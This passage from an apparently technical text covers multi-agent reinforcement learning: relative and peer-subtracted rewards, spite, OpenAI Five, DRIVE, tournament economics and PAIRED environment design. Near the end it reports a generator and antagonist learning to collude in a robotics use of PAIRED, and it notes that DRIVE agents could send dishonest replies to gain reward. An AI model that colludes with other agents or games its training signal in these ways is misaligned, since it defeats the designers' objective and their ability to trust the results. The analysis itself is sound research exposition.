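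All members of the team still receive the same advantage, so a success reinforces even a useless search query. CCPO addresses this problem with its solo attempts. Dr. MAS can change the size of each agent's advantage, but with right-or-wrong rewards, a successful attempt never gives any agent a negative advantage. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns among the problems their method leaves open.

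A group baseline can't remove the noise that teammates add, because the same teammates make different random choices in the other attempts. In the earlier example of 101 agents that each add or subtract 1, the variance of one agent's gradient estimate was 25 without a baseline. Subtracting the average of seven other joint attempts raises it to 28.6, because the expected team reward was already zero and the average only adds noise. Removing the teammates' noise requires a baseline that holds their actions fixed, as COMA's does.

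## What do agents learn when their peers' rewards are subtracted from their own?

Unlike separate attempts at a task, agents that share an episode can usually change each other's rewards. Suppose each of $n$ agents trains on its own reward minus the average reward of its peers:

$$D_i=R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

With this reference, the earlier identity for training on $R_i-C$ becomes

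$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathbb{E}[D_i]=\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathbb{E}[R_i]-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathbb{E}[R_j].$$

The second term favours actions that lower the peers' rewards. It vanishes only when the agent cannot change its peers' average reward, as when the two robots had separate belts.

Suppose an action lowers the agent's reward by $c$ and the rewards of its $n-1$ peers by $h$ in total. Training favours the action if $h/(n-1)>c$. With a single peer, any harm greater than the agent's own loss is enough. With ten peers, an action that harms only one of them has to lower that peer's reward by more than ten times the agent's own loss. The number of peers doesn't matter if the action harms them all equally. For example, an action that lowers the agent's reward by 1 and each peer's by 2 always raises the agent's relative reward by 1.

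The same subtraction also discourages agents from helping their peers. If an action earns an agent 1 and each of its peers 2, the agent's relative reward falls by 1, so it learns to take that action less often.

Including the agent itself in the average only multiplies $D_i$ by $(n-1)/n$, as with group baselines.

### Why the group cannot gain

Each agent's reward enters its own relative reward with weight $+1$ and the relative reward of each of the other $n-1$ agents with weight $-1/(n-1)$. The relative rewards therefore always sum to zero. If all the agents find a way to earn 10 more, no relative reward changes, so training doesn't reinforce the shared improvement.

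When all agents receive the same team reward, the subtraction makes every $D_i$ zero in every outcome, so the gradient is also zero. The counterfactual baseline avoids this because it compares one agent's possible actions rather than the agents' rewards.

Subtracting the peers' average is one point on a scale. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent the reward

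$$R_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the agent's level of altruism, an idea they take from psychology. If every agent has $\lambda=-1$, the game is zero-sum. At $\lambda=0$ the agents are selfish, and at $\lambda=n-1$ they all maximise the group's total reward. At $\lambda=1$ an agent values the average of its peers as much as its own reward, but in a group of four that makes each single peer worth only a third as much.

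An agent's reward can be hard to infer from its behaviour. A robot that blocks its neighbour's belt might be rewarded for the blocking itself or for its neighbour's losses. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing one group leaves the agents' own rewards ambiguous, even if their altruism levels are known. Observing the same agents in several groups can identify those rewards up to a constant if the groups behave differently enough.

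### Two dilemmas

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the stag hunt, each chooses to hunt a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

| Game | Choices of A and B | Rewards of A and B | A's relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 |
| | A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | +5 |
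| | A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | −5 |
| | Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0 |
| | A hunts hare, B stag | 3, 0 | +3 |
| | A hunts stag, B hare | 0, 3 | −3 |
| | Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | 0 |

On raw rewards, a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. On relative rewards, it gains 5 in both cases, because the other player's loss is added to its own gain. That loss is 3 if the other player cooperates and 4 if it defects.

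The players would defect in a single round even on raw rewards, so the larger gain matters more when they play repeatedly. In repeated play on raw rewards, a player can keep the other cooperating by threatening to defect in later rounds, because mutual defection gives each of them 1 instead of 3. On relative rewards this threat does not work, because mutual defection and mutual cooperation both give zero. No equilibrium of the repeated game includes any cooperation, because a player who always defects never gets a negative relative reward and gets 5 whenever the other cooperates.

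Subtracting the partner's reward changes the stag hunt more. On raw rewards, hunting stag is the better choice if the partner does so more than three quarters of the time, so two hunters who expect it of each other have no reason to stop. Once each trains on the difference in rewards, hare is better whatever the partner does. A hunter who deserts a partner gives up 1, but the partner loses 4. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the partner's reward, staying with the stag is worth $4+4\lambda$ and deserting is worth 3, so subtracting more than a quarter of the partner's reward is enough to remove the equilibrium in which both hunt stag.

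### Two firms

Two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If each maximises its own profit, they settle at an output of 4 each. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

Now let each firm maximise its profit minus the other's. With outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$, the first firm's objective is

$$(q_1-q_2)(12-q_1-q_2)=(12q_1-q_1^2)-(12q_2-q_2^2).$$

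Neither firm's objective contains a term that combines the two outputs, so each firm's best output is 6 whatever the other produces. Total output rises to 12, and the price and both profits fall to zero.

The first firm to raise its output earns less than before. If it goes from 4 to 6 while the other stays at 4, the price drops to 2. Its profit falls from 16 to 12, but the other firm's falls from 16 to 8, so the first firm is now 4 ahead.

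With a general weight $\lambda$ on the other firm's profit, each firm produces $12/(3+\lambda)$.

| Weight on the other's profit | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

The result would be the same with more firms. A firm's profit minus its rivals' average profit is the price times the difference between its output and their average output. If all firms produce the same amount and the price is above zero, a firm can therefore earn more than its rivals by producing slightly more.

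If the price formula reflects what buyers are willing to pay, raising each firm's output from 4 to 6 makes the buyers better off by 40, while the two firms together lose 32. Whether a relative objective does damage therefore depends partly on whether the designer cares about the agents' rewards or about people outside the game, such as the buyers.

### Spite and imitation

Agents can end up pursuing relative rewards even when their peers' rewards aren't subtracted from their own. In evolutionary biology, a behaviour is stable if a rare mutant that behaves differently can't do better than the rest of the population. The standard theory assumes an infinite population, in which one mutant has no effect on the others' average payoff. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to finite populations and found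 that stable behaviour is "spiteful", meaning that individuals act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. The spite is stronger in smaller populations, which fits the factor of $1/(n-1)$ in the gradient, since harming one opponent changes the competitors' average more when there are fewer of them.

Schaffer then applied the idea to markets. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that when firms have market power, competition does not always weed out those that fail to maximise profit, contrary to what economists had argued. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it hurts its profit-maximising rivals more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. In the two-firm example, the firm that moved from 4 to 6 gave up some profit but reduced its rival's profit by more.

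Imitation has the same effect. Vega Redondo (1996) studied firms that tend to copy successful rivals and occasionally try something else. In the long run they all produce the competitive output, at which price equals the cost of one more unit. Suppose both firms in the example produce 4 and one experiments with 5. The price falls to 3, so the experimenter earns 15 and the other earns 12. Both earn less than before, but the experimenter earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to other kinds of games, including the use of common resources.

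In *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) had 45 students play 60 rounds of a market game in groups of three. The price was 120 minus total output, and there were no production costs. Joint profit was highest if each student produced 20, self-interested players would settle at 30, and 40 each would bring the price to zero. The most common choice was 40. Average output was about 34, and profits were about 40% below what they would have been at 30. The students didn't know how their payoffs were calculated, but they saw what the others chose and earned, which encourages copying. However, two earlier experiments found that seeing rivals' results makes people compete harder even when they know enough to work out the self-interested equilibrium.

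Apesteguia and colleagues proved that imitation can lead firms to any common output if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs and firms can adjust output in small enough steps. The lower-cost firm can earn the most after a small change in either direction, so the others copy its moves away from the competitive output as well as towards it. In the experiment, however, giving one player in each group a bonus of 50 points per round did not significantly change behaviour.

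Training can have a similar effect when several agents learn in a shared environment and the engineer keeps copying the one with the highest score. This selection favours agents that hold the others back, even though each agent's reward counts only its own results.

### Why a policy can still learn by playing itself

In self-play, one policy often controls every player. When the players' relative rewards sum to zero, the average reward stays at zero no matter how good the policy becomes, so the policy may seem to have nothing to learn from.

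The prisoner's dilemma shows why a shared policy can still learn from relative rewards. If A cooperates with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, A's expected relative reward is $5(q-p)$. When both are copies of one policy, $p=q$ and this expected reward is always zero. But A's update multiplies A's relative reward by the score of A's own actions, so it measures the effect of changing $p$ with $q$ fixed, which is $-5$. B's update likewise measures the effect of changing $q$ with $p$ fixed, which is also $-5$ for B. Both updates therefore push the shared policy towards defection, although its average relative reward stays at zero.

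More generally, let $J(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the first player's expected relative reward in a symmetric game. For two copies of one policy, $J(\theta,\theta)=0$, so

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}J+\nabla_{\theta_2}J=0.$$

The learning rule uses only the first term and leaves out the second, the effect through the opponent's copy. The first term can be large even though the sum of the two is zero. Treating the state value as a fixed number during an update is the same kind of omission.

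In a contest of skill such as chess, the designer wants this omission because it trains the policy to find moves that would beat its current self. In the prisoner's dilemma, the omission does harm even when peers' rewards are not subtracted. If a copy ignores its effect through the other, the slope is $-(1+p)$ and the copy learns to defect. If the gradient ran through both copies, the slope would be $3-2p$, which is always positive, and the policy would learn to cooperate.

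### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a relative reward of this kind to train OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how copies of one policy controlled all five heroes on a team. The policy played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it could still handle strategies its latest version no longer used. Because average reward doesn't measure progress in such games, OpenAI measured skill against a fixed pool of 83 reference agents.

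Each hero earned 5 for a win and smaller rewards for intermediate results, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold and $-1$ for dying. The system subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward.

Winning is already zero-sum, but gathering gold isn't. Early in a game, a hero earned a reward of 6 for gathering 1,000 units of gold, more than for a win. Without the subtraction, two copies of the policy could both have earned a lot by gathering gold and leaving each other alone. With the subtraction, neither team gains any reward from gold if both gather the same amount. The second term in the gradient also does no harm here, because making the enemy worse off is part of winning.

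A parameter called team spirit, $\tau$, set how far teammates shared their rewards. If $\rho_i$ is a hero's individual reward and $\bar\rho$ its team's average, then together with the subtraction the hero trained on

$$(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho-\bar\rho_{\text{enemy}}.$$

| Team spirit | Weight on own reward | On each teammate's | On each enemy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 |
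| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

OpenAI wanted the heroes to play for the team, which means $\tau=1$, but it started training at $\tau=0.3$ because lower values made the gradient less noisy early on. It raised $\tau$ to 1 over the course of training. At 0.3, a hero gained more from reducing one enemy's reward by 1 than from increasing one teammate's by 3.

Berner and colleagues also compared fixed values of team spirit in smaller runs. Zero gave the fastest progress at the very start, and 0.5 was best at intermediate skill levels. They expected 1.0 to be best later, but the comparison covered only early training.

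### From competition to cooperation in Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the reward in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each player was a separate network that learned by estimating the value of each action. The player who missed the ball always received $-1$, while the reward for scoring ranged from $+1$ to $-1$ across experiments.

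These rewards can be placed on the scale of altruism. Suppose a player's basic reward is $-1$ for missing the ball and 0 otherwise. If we add $\lambda$ times the opponent's reward, the player who scores gets $-\lambda$. Ordinary Pong gives $+1$ for scoring, so it is the basic game with $\lambda = -1$, where the opponent's reward is subtracted from the player's own. The table shows averages over ten games after training.

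| Reward for scoring | Weight on the opponent's reward | Paddle hits per point | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | +0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | +1 | 654.7 | 393 |

With a positive weight of 0.75 or more, the two agents sometimes kept the ball going almost indefinitely by moving to the upper edge of the field and hitting it straight across. They didn't manage this in every game, so the averages in the last two rows are very uncertain, with standard deviations above 500 hits.

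The purely selfish agents, which gave the opponent's reward a weight of zero, avoided playing. The player who had just scored was supposed to serve, but it could only lose reward or get nothing from a new point. The agents served only through the small share of random actions that the experiment forced on them, so a serve took about 400 frames. Subtracting the opponent's reward made a point worth playing, since each player could now expect to win as much as it lost.

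Two equally good players should expect an average of zero in the competitive version, but in most situations both networks predicted about $+0.5$. Tampuu and colleagues attributed this to their learning method's known tendency to overestimate values.

### Exchanging differences instead of competing on them

Agents can compare rewards to cooperate as well as to compete. In a social dilemma, each agent does best by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if none did. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), a method in which agents compare rewards in order to escape such dilemmas. DRIVE adds an exchange between neighbouring agents after every step.

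1. An agent whose result was at least as good as its critic expected sends its reward $u_i$ to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour $j$ replies with the difference $\Delta=\bar u_j-u_i$, where $\bar u_j$ is its own average reward in the current round of training.
3. The first agent adds $\Delta$ to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts $\Delta$ from its own.

Suppose A keeps defecting in the prisoner's dilemma while B keeps cooperating. A sends 5 and B, whose average is 0, replies with $-5$. A's reward becomes 0 and B's becomes 5. When both cooperate or both defect, the differences are zero and their rewards don't change.

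| Choices of A and B | A's own reward | A's relative reward | A's reward under DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, cooperating is better whatever B does. A relative objective rewards an agent for being ahead of its peers, whereas DRIVE makes it transfer the difference to them. The first agent's own reward cancels, because $u_i+(\bar u_j-u_i)=\bar u_j$, so it trains on its neighbour's average reward. Its action can still change that average, but now it gains by raising it. The exchange between two agents also leaves their total reward unchanged, so mutual cooperation still yields more than mutual defection, while both yielded zero under the relative objective.

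An agent with several neighbours uses only the lowest reply, so it receives the average of its worst-off neighbour. Exploiting one of ten neighbours therefore reduces what it receives as much as exploiting its only neighbour would.

(The shorter conference version by Altmann and colleagues prints the two exchange terms with their signs reversed. Taken literally, that formula would give the defector 10.)

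The payoffs in the table assume that exploitation has lasted long enough to bring the neighbour's average down to zero. After a long period of mutual cooperation, B's average is 3. If A then defects once, it receives $5+(3-5)=3$, about what it would have earned by cooperating. The method therefore hardly punishes a single defection, but the penalty grows as continued defection lowers B's average.

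Earlier methods let agents reward each other with incentives of a fixed size. One of them, MATE, needs an incentive of at least 1 in this game, and at least 10 if all the rewards are multiplied by ten. DRIVE's incentives are differences between rewards, so they scale with the rewards. Normalising each agent's own returns also makes learning insensitive to scale, but Altmann and colleagues point out that it leaves the agents in the same dilemma, and they still learn to defect.

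Altmann and colleagues tested the methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in two kinds of grid game, with 20 runs each. In the coin game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. With two agents and relative rewards, an agent would get 3 for taking the other's coin and only 1 for taking its own. In the harvest game, twelve agents pick apples that grow back only if enough are left.

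When rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the grid games, with MATE slightly ahead in the harvest game. When rewards rose or decayed during training, DRIVE kept cooperation at about the same level, while MATE got worse in nearly every case. Cooperation under DRIVE dipped when rewards swung down to almost zero, but soon recovered.

The comparison with another method, inequity aversion, is less informative. Inequity aversion reduces an agent's reward by $\beta$ times its lead over a peer, or by $\alpha$ times its lag behind one. With the rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, $\beta$ must be at least 0.4 to remove the advantage of defecting against a cooperator. The experiments used $\beta=0.05$ and $\alpha=5$, which barely reduces that advantage and makes being exploited much worse.

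Altmann and colleagues claim only that the exchange gives agents a reason to cooperate, not that learning always converges to cooperation. The exchange relies on honest replies. An agent that reports an average below its true one lowers its neighbour's reward and, since it subtracts the same difference, raises its own.

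## When does comparison with peers help training?

The two robots on separate belts have good and bad days together because they share a power supply. If one robot earns 12 on a day when the other earns 5, the first probably worked well. If both earn 12, the power was probably good. We can therefore use a peer's reward to estimate how much of an agent's reward was luck.

### Removing common noise

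Write agent $i$'s reward as

$$R_i=m_i+c+e_i,$$

where $m_i$ is the agent's own contribution, $c$ is common noise with variance $C$, and $e_i$ is private noise with variance $E$. All the noise terms are independent and average zero. For a given action, the variance of the reward is $C+E$.

The average reward of $n-1$ peers contains the same $c$, plus an average of $n-1$ private terms, which has variance $E/(n-1)$. Subtracting it cancels $c$ and leaves

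$$E+\frac{E}{n-1}=E\Big(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\Big).$$

The subtraction removes the common noise but adds the peers' private noise, so it helps only if $C>E/(n-1)$.

An agent can also subtract a fraction $\beta$ of the peer average. The variance is then

$$(1-\beta)^2C+E+\frac{\beta^2E}{n-1}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best weight,

$$\beta^*=\frac{C}{C+E/(n-1)}.$$

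For five agents with $E=1$, the variances are as follows.

| Common noise $C$ | Nothing subtracted | Peer average subtracted | Best weight | Variance at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 1.07 |

Reward noise increases the variance of the gradient estimate by the noise variance times the average squared score. Suppose the agent chooses with equal probability between two actions whose average rewards differ by 1, and the learning rule already subtracts the state value. The score is ±½, the gradient is 0.25, and the variance of the estimate is a quarter of the variance in the table. With $C=9$, the agent needs 40 draws to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient, or 5 if it also subtracts the peer average's deviation from its expected value.

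The peer average enters as a deviation from its expected value because subtracting the raw average can add variance. If the peers earn 3 more than the agent on average, perhaps because they have easier belts, subtracting their raw average adds as much variance to this estimate as common noise with $C=9$. The peers' exploration also counts as private noise, since their randomly chosen actions change what they earn.

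A peer average helps only with luck that the critic can't observe. If a gauge shows the power level before the robots act, for example, the state value can already account for it. Separate attempts at the same task don't help with unobserved luck unless the simulator repeats the same random events in each attempt. Peers in the same episode share the luck, but the agent may be able to affect their rewards.

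The weight that best reduces noise can then create bad incentives. In the earlier example of two robots on one belt, subtracting $\beta$ times B's reward makes A's expected update $-0.25+0.75\beta$. Robot A therefore learns to block the belt whenever $\beta$ is above one third, but when common noise is strong, the weight that best reduces it is close to 1.

### Peers as evidence in economics

Economists asked the same question about pay. An employer sees a worker's output, which depends on effort and luck, but not the effort itself. In 1979, Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell each showed that an additional measurement is worth using in a pay contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort that the output doesn't. A colleague's output can meet this condition even though it carries no information about the worker's effort by itself. It helps the employer estimate the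 luck they shared, which makes the worker's own output more informative about effort.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition between agents is valuable only for extracting information. The formula for the best weight is consistent with this, since it gives zero when there is no common noise.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), discusses an accounting rule that pay should depend only on what the worker controls. Paying workers relative to their colleagues, whose output they don't control, seems to break this rule, but the comparison filters out some of the luck that already affects their own output. An action-independent baseline similarly must not depend on the agent's own action.

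Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied a sharper form of comparison. Two workers invest in their skills, and the one with the higher output receives a prize $W_1$ while the other receives $W_2$. At the symmetric equilibrium, each worker invests up to the point where

$$k'(\mu)=(W_1-W_2)\,g(0).$$

Here $k'(\mu)$ is the marginal cost of skill, and $g(0)$ is the probability density of a tie in luck, which is the rate at which a small improvement raises the chance of winning. If a unit of output is worth $V$, a prize gap of $V/g(0)$ makes workers invest as much as they would if paid $V$ per unit. The two schemes are equally good for risk-neutral workers.

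Workers who dislike risk care about noise. Comparing a worker with one rival cancels the common noise but doubles the private variance (the formula above with $n=2$). Lazear and Rosen pointed out that a fixed standard avoids this doubling, so it is less risky when there is no common noise.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, extended the analysis to any number of workers. They described a rival's output as a random standard, useful only if its randomness closely matches the worker's own luck. Without common noise, the best individual contracts beat the best tournament. To prove this, they replaced the tournament with a contract that pays each level of output the average prize it would have won. The incentive to work stays the same, but pay no longer depends on the rivals' luck. Replacing a noisy baseline with its expected value has the same effect when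 there is no common noise to cancel. When common noise is strong enough, the tournament beats individual contracts. With enough workers, it does as well as a contract set by an employer who can observe the common noise directly, just as $E/(n-1)$ shrinks to zero in the formula for the peer average.

The economics doesn't carry over completely to reinforcement learning. An employer has to compensate workers for bearing risk, whereas a learning rule needs more samples when rewards are noisy. Tournaments also reward rank and ignore the margin of victory. They can therefore favour an action that doesn't have the highest average reward, as GRPO can with groups of two attempts, especially if the agent can choose how risky its actions are. The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model couldn't choose their risk, and they didn't communicate or collude.

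Holmström warned that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. He also argued that filtering out luck can do harm even when colleagues have no contact. In his example, removing the full effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, because a company's gain from a high price depends partly on how much it invested. For the same reason, the weight on a peer average has to be the same for every action the agent could take, so that the reference stays action-independent.

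### Information from after the action

A peer's reward usually arrives after the agent has acted, but a baseline can still use such later information if it reveals nothing about the agent's action.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) gives the example of a soccer game in which Alice plays badly but wins because her new teammate, Megan, is a strong player. An ordinary baseline assumes a teammate of average strength, so the win reinforces Alice's mistakes. A baseline can take Megan's skill into account, even though it became apparent only during the game, because Alice's play didn't cause it. A win was likely with such a strong teammate, so Alice then gets little credit for it.

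Let $\Phi$ be any information from the episode, including what happens after the action. If $\Phi$ is independent of the action given the situation, the expected return $V(s,\Phi)$ is a valid baseline, by the same cancellation as before. Mesnard and colleagues also proved that this baseline predicts the return with mean squared error no higher than the ordinary state value's. More accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient estimate, as the ad hoc teamwork example showed.

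A peer's result can serve as $\Phi$ if the agent can't have influenced it. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected return given the peer average is the state value plus $\beta^*$ times the difference between the peer average and its expected value. A network that learns $V(s,\Phi)$, with the peer average as $\Phi$, would therefore learn the best weight, $\beta^*$, from data.

If $\Phi$ does reveal something about the action, a correction is sometimes possible. Let $P(a\mid s,\Phi)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$, judged with $\Phi$ in hand. Multiplying the baseline by $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/P(a\mid s,\Phi)$ restores the cancellation:

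$$\sum_aP(a\mid s,\Phi)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{P(a\mid s,\Phi)}\,V(s,\Phi)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=V(s,\Phi)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0.$$

The correction fails if $\Phi$ rules out an action that the policy could have taken, because it then divides by zero. On the shared belt, B's reward reveals exactly which action A took, so no weighting can correct the baseline. Even when the correction works, the weights can add variance.

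Mesnard and colleagues built a system that learns a suitable $\Phi$, so a person doesn't have to choose it. One network summarises the whole episode. A second predicts the return from the situation and the summary, and a third predicts the action from the same inputs. Training favours summaries that help predict the return and penalises those that help predict the action.

In the first test, the agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and has to choose the same number. Random noise changes the reward, and after each choice the agent receives feedback that mixes information about the number, the action and the noise. As the noise grew, the ordinary policy gradient performed much worse, while the new method's performance hardly changed. The new method did slightly worse with very little noise than with more, because its summaries still contained some information about the action. Weakening the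 penalty for including that information badly damaged performance.

In a second test, an agent could pick up a key, then collect ten apples, then use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth either 1 or 10, chosen at random for each episode, so all ten earned 10 or 100. This variation made the effect of the key very hard to detect. An ordinary actor-critic method needed about 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time, and the new method learned much faster. When apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the task.

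### Choosing tasks by the gap between two agents

Comparison can also help training by showing which tasks are worth practising. An agent learns little from tasks it always solves or from tasks nobody could solve.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, presented PAIRED, a method in which three agents learn together. A generator builds an environment, such as a maze. The protagonist, which is the agent the training is for, attempts it, and so does the antagonist. The generator and the antagonist both train on the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist trains on the negative of this gap.

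The gap is a proxy for regret, the best return any policy could have achieved in that environment minus the agent's return. The best policy is usually unknown, so the antagonist takes its place.

Suppose an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus 0.01 for each step, and an agent that fails earns nothing.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
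| Trivial, 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Hard, 30 steps | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Harder, 60 steps | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The generator gets the highest reward from the 30-step maze, the easiest one that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the gap between their returns on that maze closes, and the 60-step maze gives the highest reward. A generator trained only to minimise the protagonist's return would not be rewarded for choosing a hard maze over an impossible one. Random generation wouldn't adapt to what the protagonist has learned.

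The same subtraction affects the three agents differently. The protagonist and antagonist run through separate copies of the maze, so neither can affect the other's return. For the protagonist, the antagonist's return is therefore an action-independent baseline that can remove some of the noise caused by differences between mazes. The generator's choice of maze affects both returns, so the gap between them is a relative-performance objective for the generator. It can increase its reward by making the protagonist fail or the antagonist succeed, and the incentive to make the antagonist succeed keeps the mazes solvable.

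Dennis and colleagues proved that if the system reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy, meaning one whose largest regret over all environments is as small as possible. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. A minimax-regret policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that returns differ more between any success and any failure than between two successes or two failures. However, the theorem doesn't show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

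### The PAIRED experiments

In the main experiment, the generator placed the agent, the goal and then obstacles one at a time on a grid. The agents saw only the part of the grid near them. Dennis and colleagues measured progress by the length of the shortest path in the mazes that agents solved. This length grew under PAIRED but not under random generation or with generators that minimised the agent's return.

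They then tested the agents on mazes that a person had designed, with 10 trials for each of five training runs.

| Test | PAIRED | Generator that minimises the agent's return | Random generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The advantage is clear on these two tests, but 18% is only 9 successes in 50 trials, and all three methods did well on simple test layouts.

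In a second experiment, the generator applied forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Dennis and colleagues limited these forces for the first 300 rounds of training. When they removed the limit, a generator that minimised the robot's return drove that return to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's generator kept the task solvable, and the resulting policy performed better when the physics changed.

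### How well does the gap measure what an agent can learn?

PAIRED depends on the antagonist staying ahead of the protagonist. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the generator can't keep training the protagonist. Training stalls once the protagonist is as good as the antagonist, even if both are still poor.

A task can also be too hard for both agents at first. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that both then fail, the gap is zero, and the antagonist gets no signal to help it improve. True regret would be high in such a task, because a better policy could solve it.

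Dennis and colleagues had each agent attempt the environment several times and used the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average as their estimate, instead of the simple gap. One success by the antagonist shows that a maze can be solved, so this estimate can detect solvable mazes even when the antagonist usually fails.

It also pays the generator for luck. Suppose both agents solve a maze with probability $p$ and success is worth 1. If the antagonist has two attempts, the expected estimate is

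$$1-(1-p)^2-p=p(1-p),$$

although the two agents are equally good. With four attempts and $p=0.5$, it is 0.44.

The expression $p(1-p)$ is also used alone as a score called learnability, which requires only one agent's success rate. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes it as a leading alternative to regret, partly because computing regret requires an optimal policy, which is generally unavailable. For tasks with only success or failure, learnability is the variance of the return, so it is as high for a maze whose outcome depends on a coin flip as for one the agent has learned to solve half the time.

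The table compares the estimates for two equally skilled agents. The second column shows how much the success rate could still rise.

| Maze | Possible improvement | Gap between averages | Antagonist's best of two attempts, minus the protagonist's average | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, but neither agent has solved it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Depends on a coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
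| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three estimates shows that the first maze is worth practising or distinguishes the half-learned maze from the coin flip. The gap between averages doesn't reward the coin flip, but it detects the half-learned maze only if the antagonist is ahead.

A generator that maximises regret can choose unhelpful tasks even when it measures regret exactly. Suppose the goal lies at the end of one of two identical corridors, and the agent has time to try only one. An agent that knew where the goal was would always succeed, but this agent can succeed only half the time, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. If its regret in every other maze is 0.4 or less, the generator will keep proposing the two corridors, and the agent won't improve elsewhere. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows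 experimentally that training can stall in this way. It introduces ReMiDi, a method that keeps the guarantee on the largest regret and continues to learn in the remaining environments.

### When the generator helps one side

A generator can widen the gap between the antagonist and the protagonist without finding a task that teaches the protagonist anything. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED in robotics, where the generator changed the resistance of a joint while the agents were moving. The generator was supposed to test both agents fairly, but it had an incentive to help the antagonist, and the two learned to collude.

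If the generator completes a maze before either agent starts, both agents at least face the same walls. A generator that acts during the episode can respond to how each agent moves. It can make the task easier for an agent that behaves in a particular way, and the antagonist can learn to behave that way. The gap between the antagonist's and protagonist's returns then measures how well the generator and antagonist cooperate, and the protagonist may learn nothing useful from its losses.

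### Asymmetric self-play

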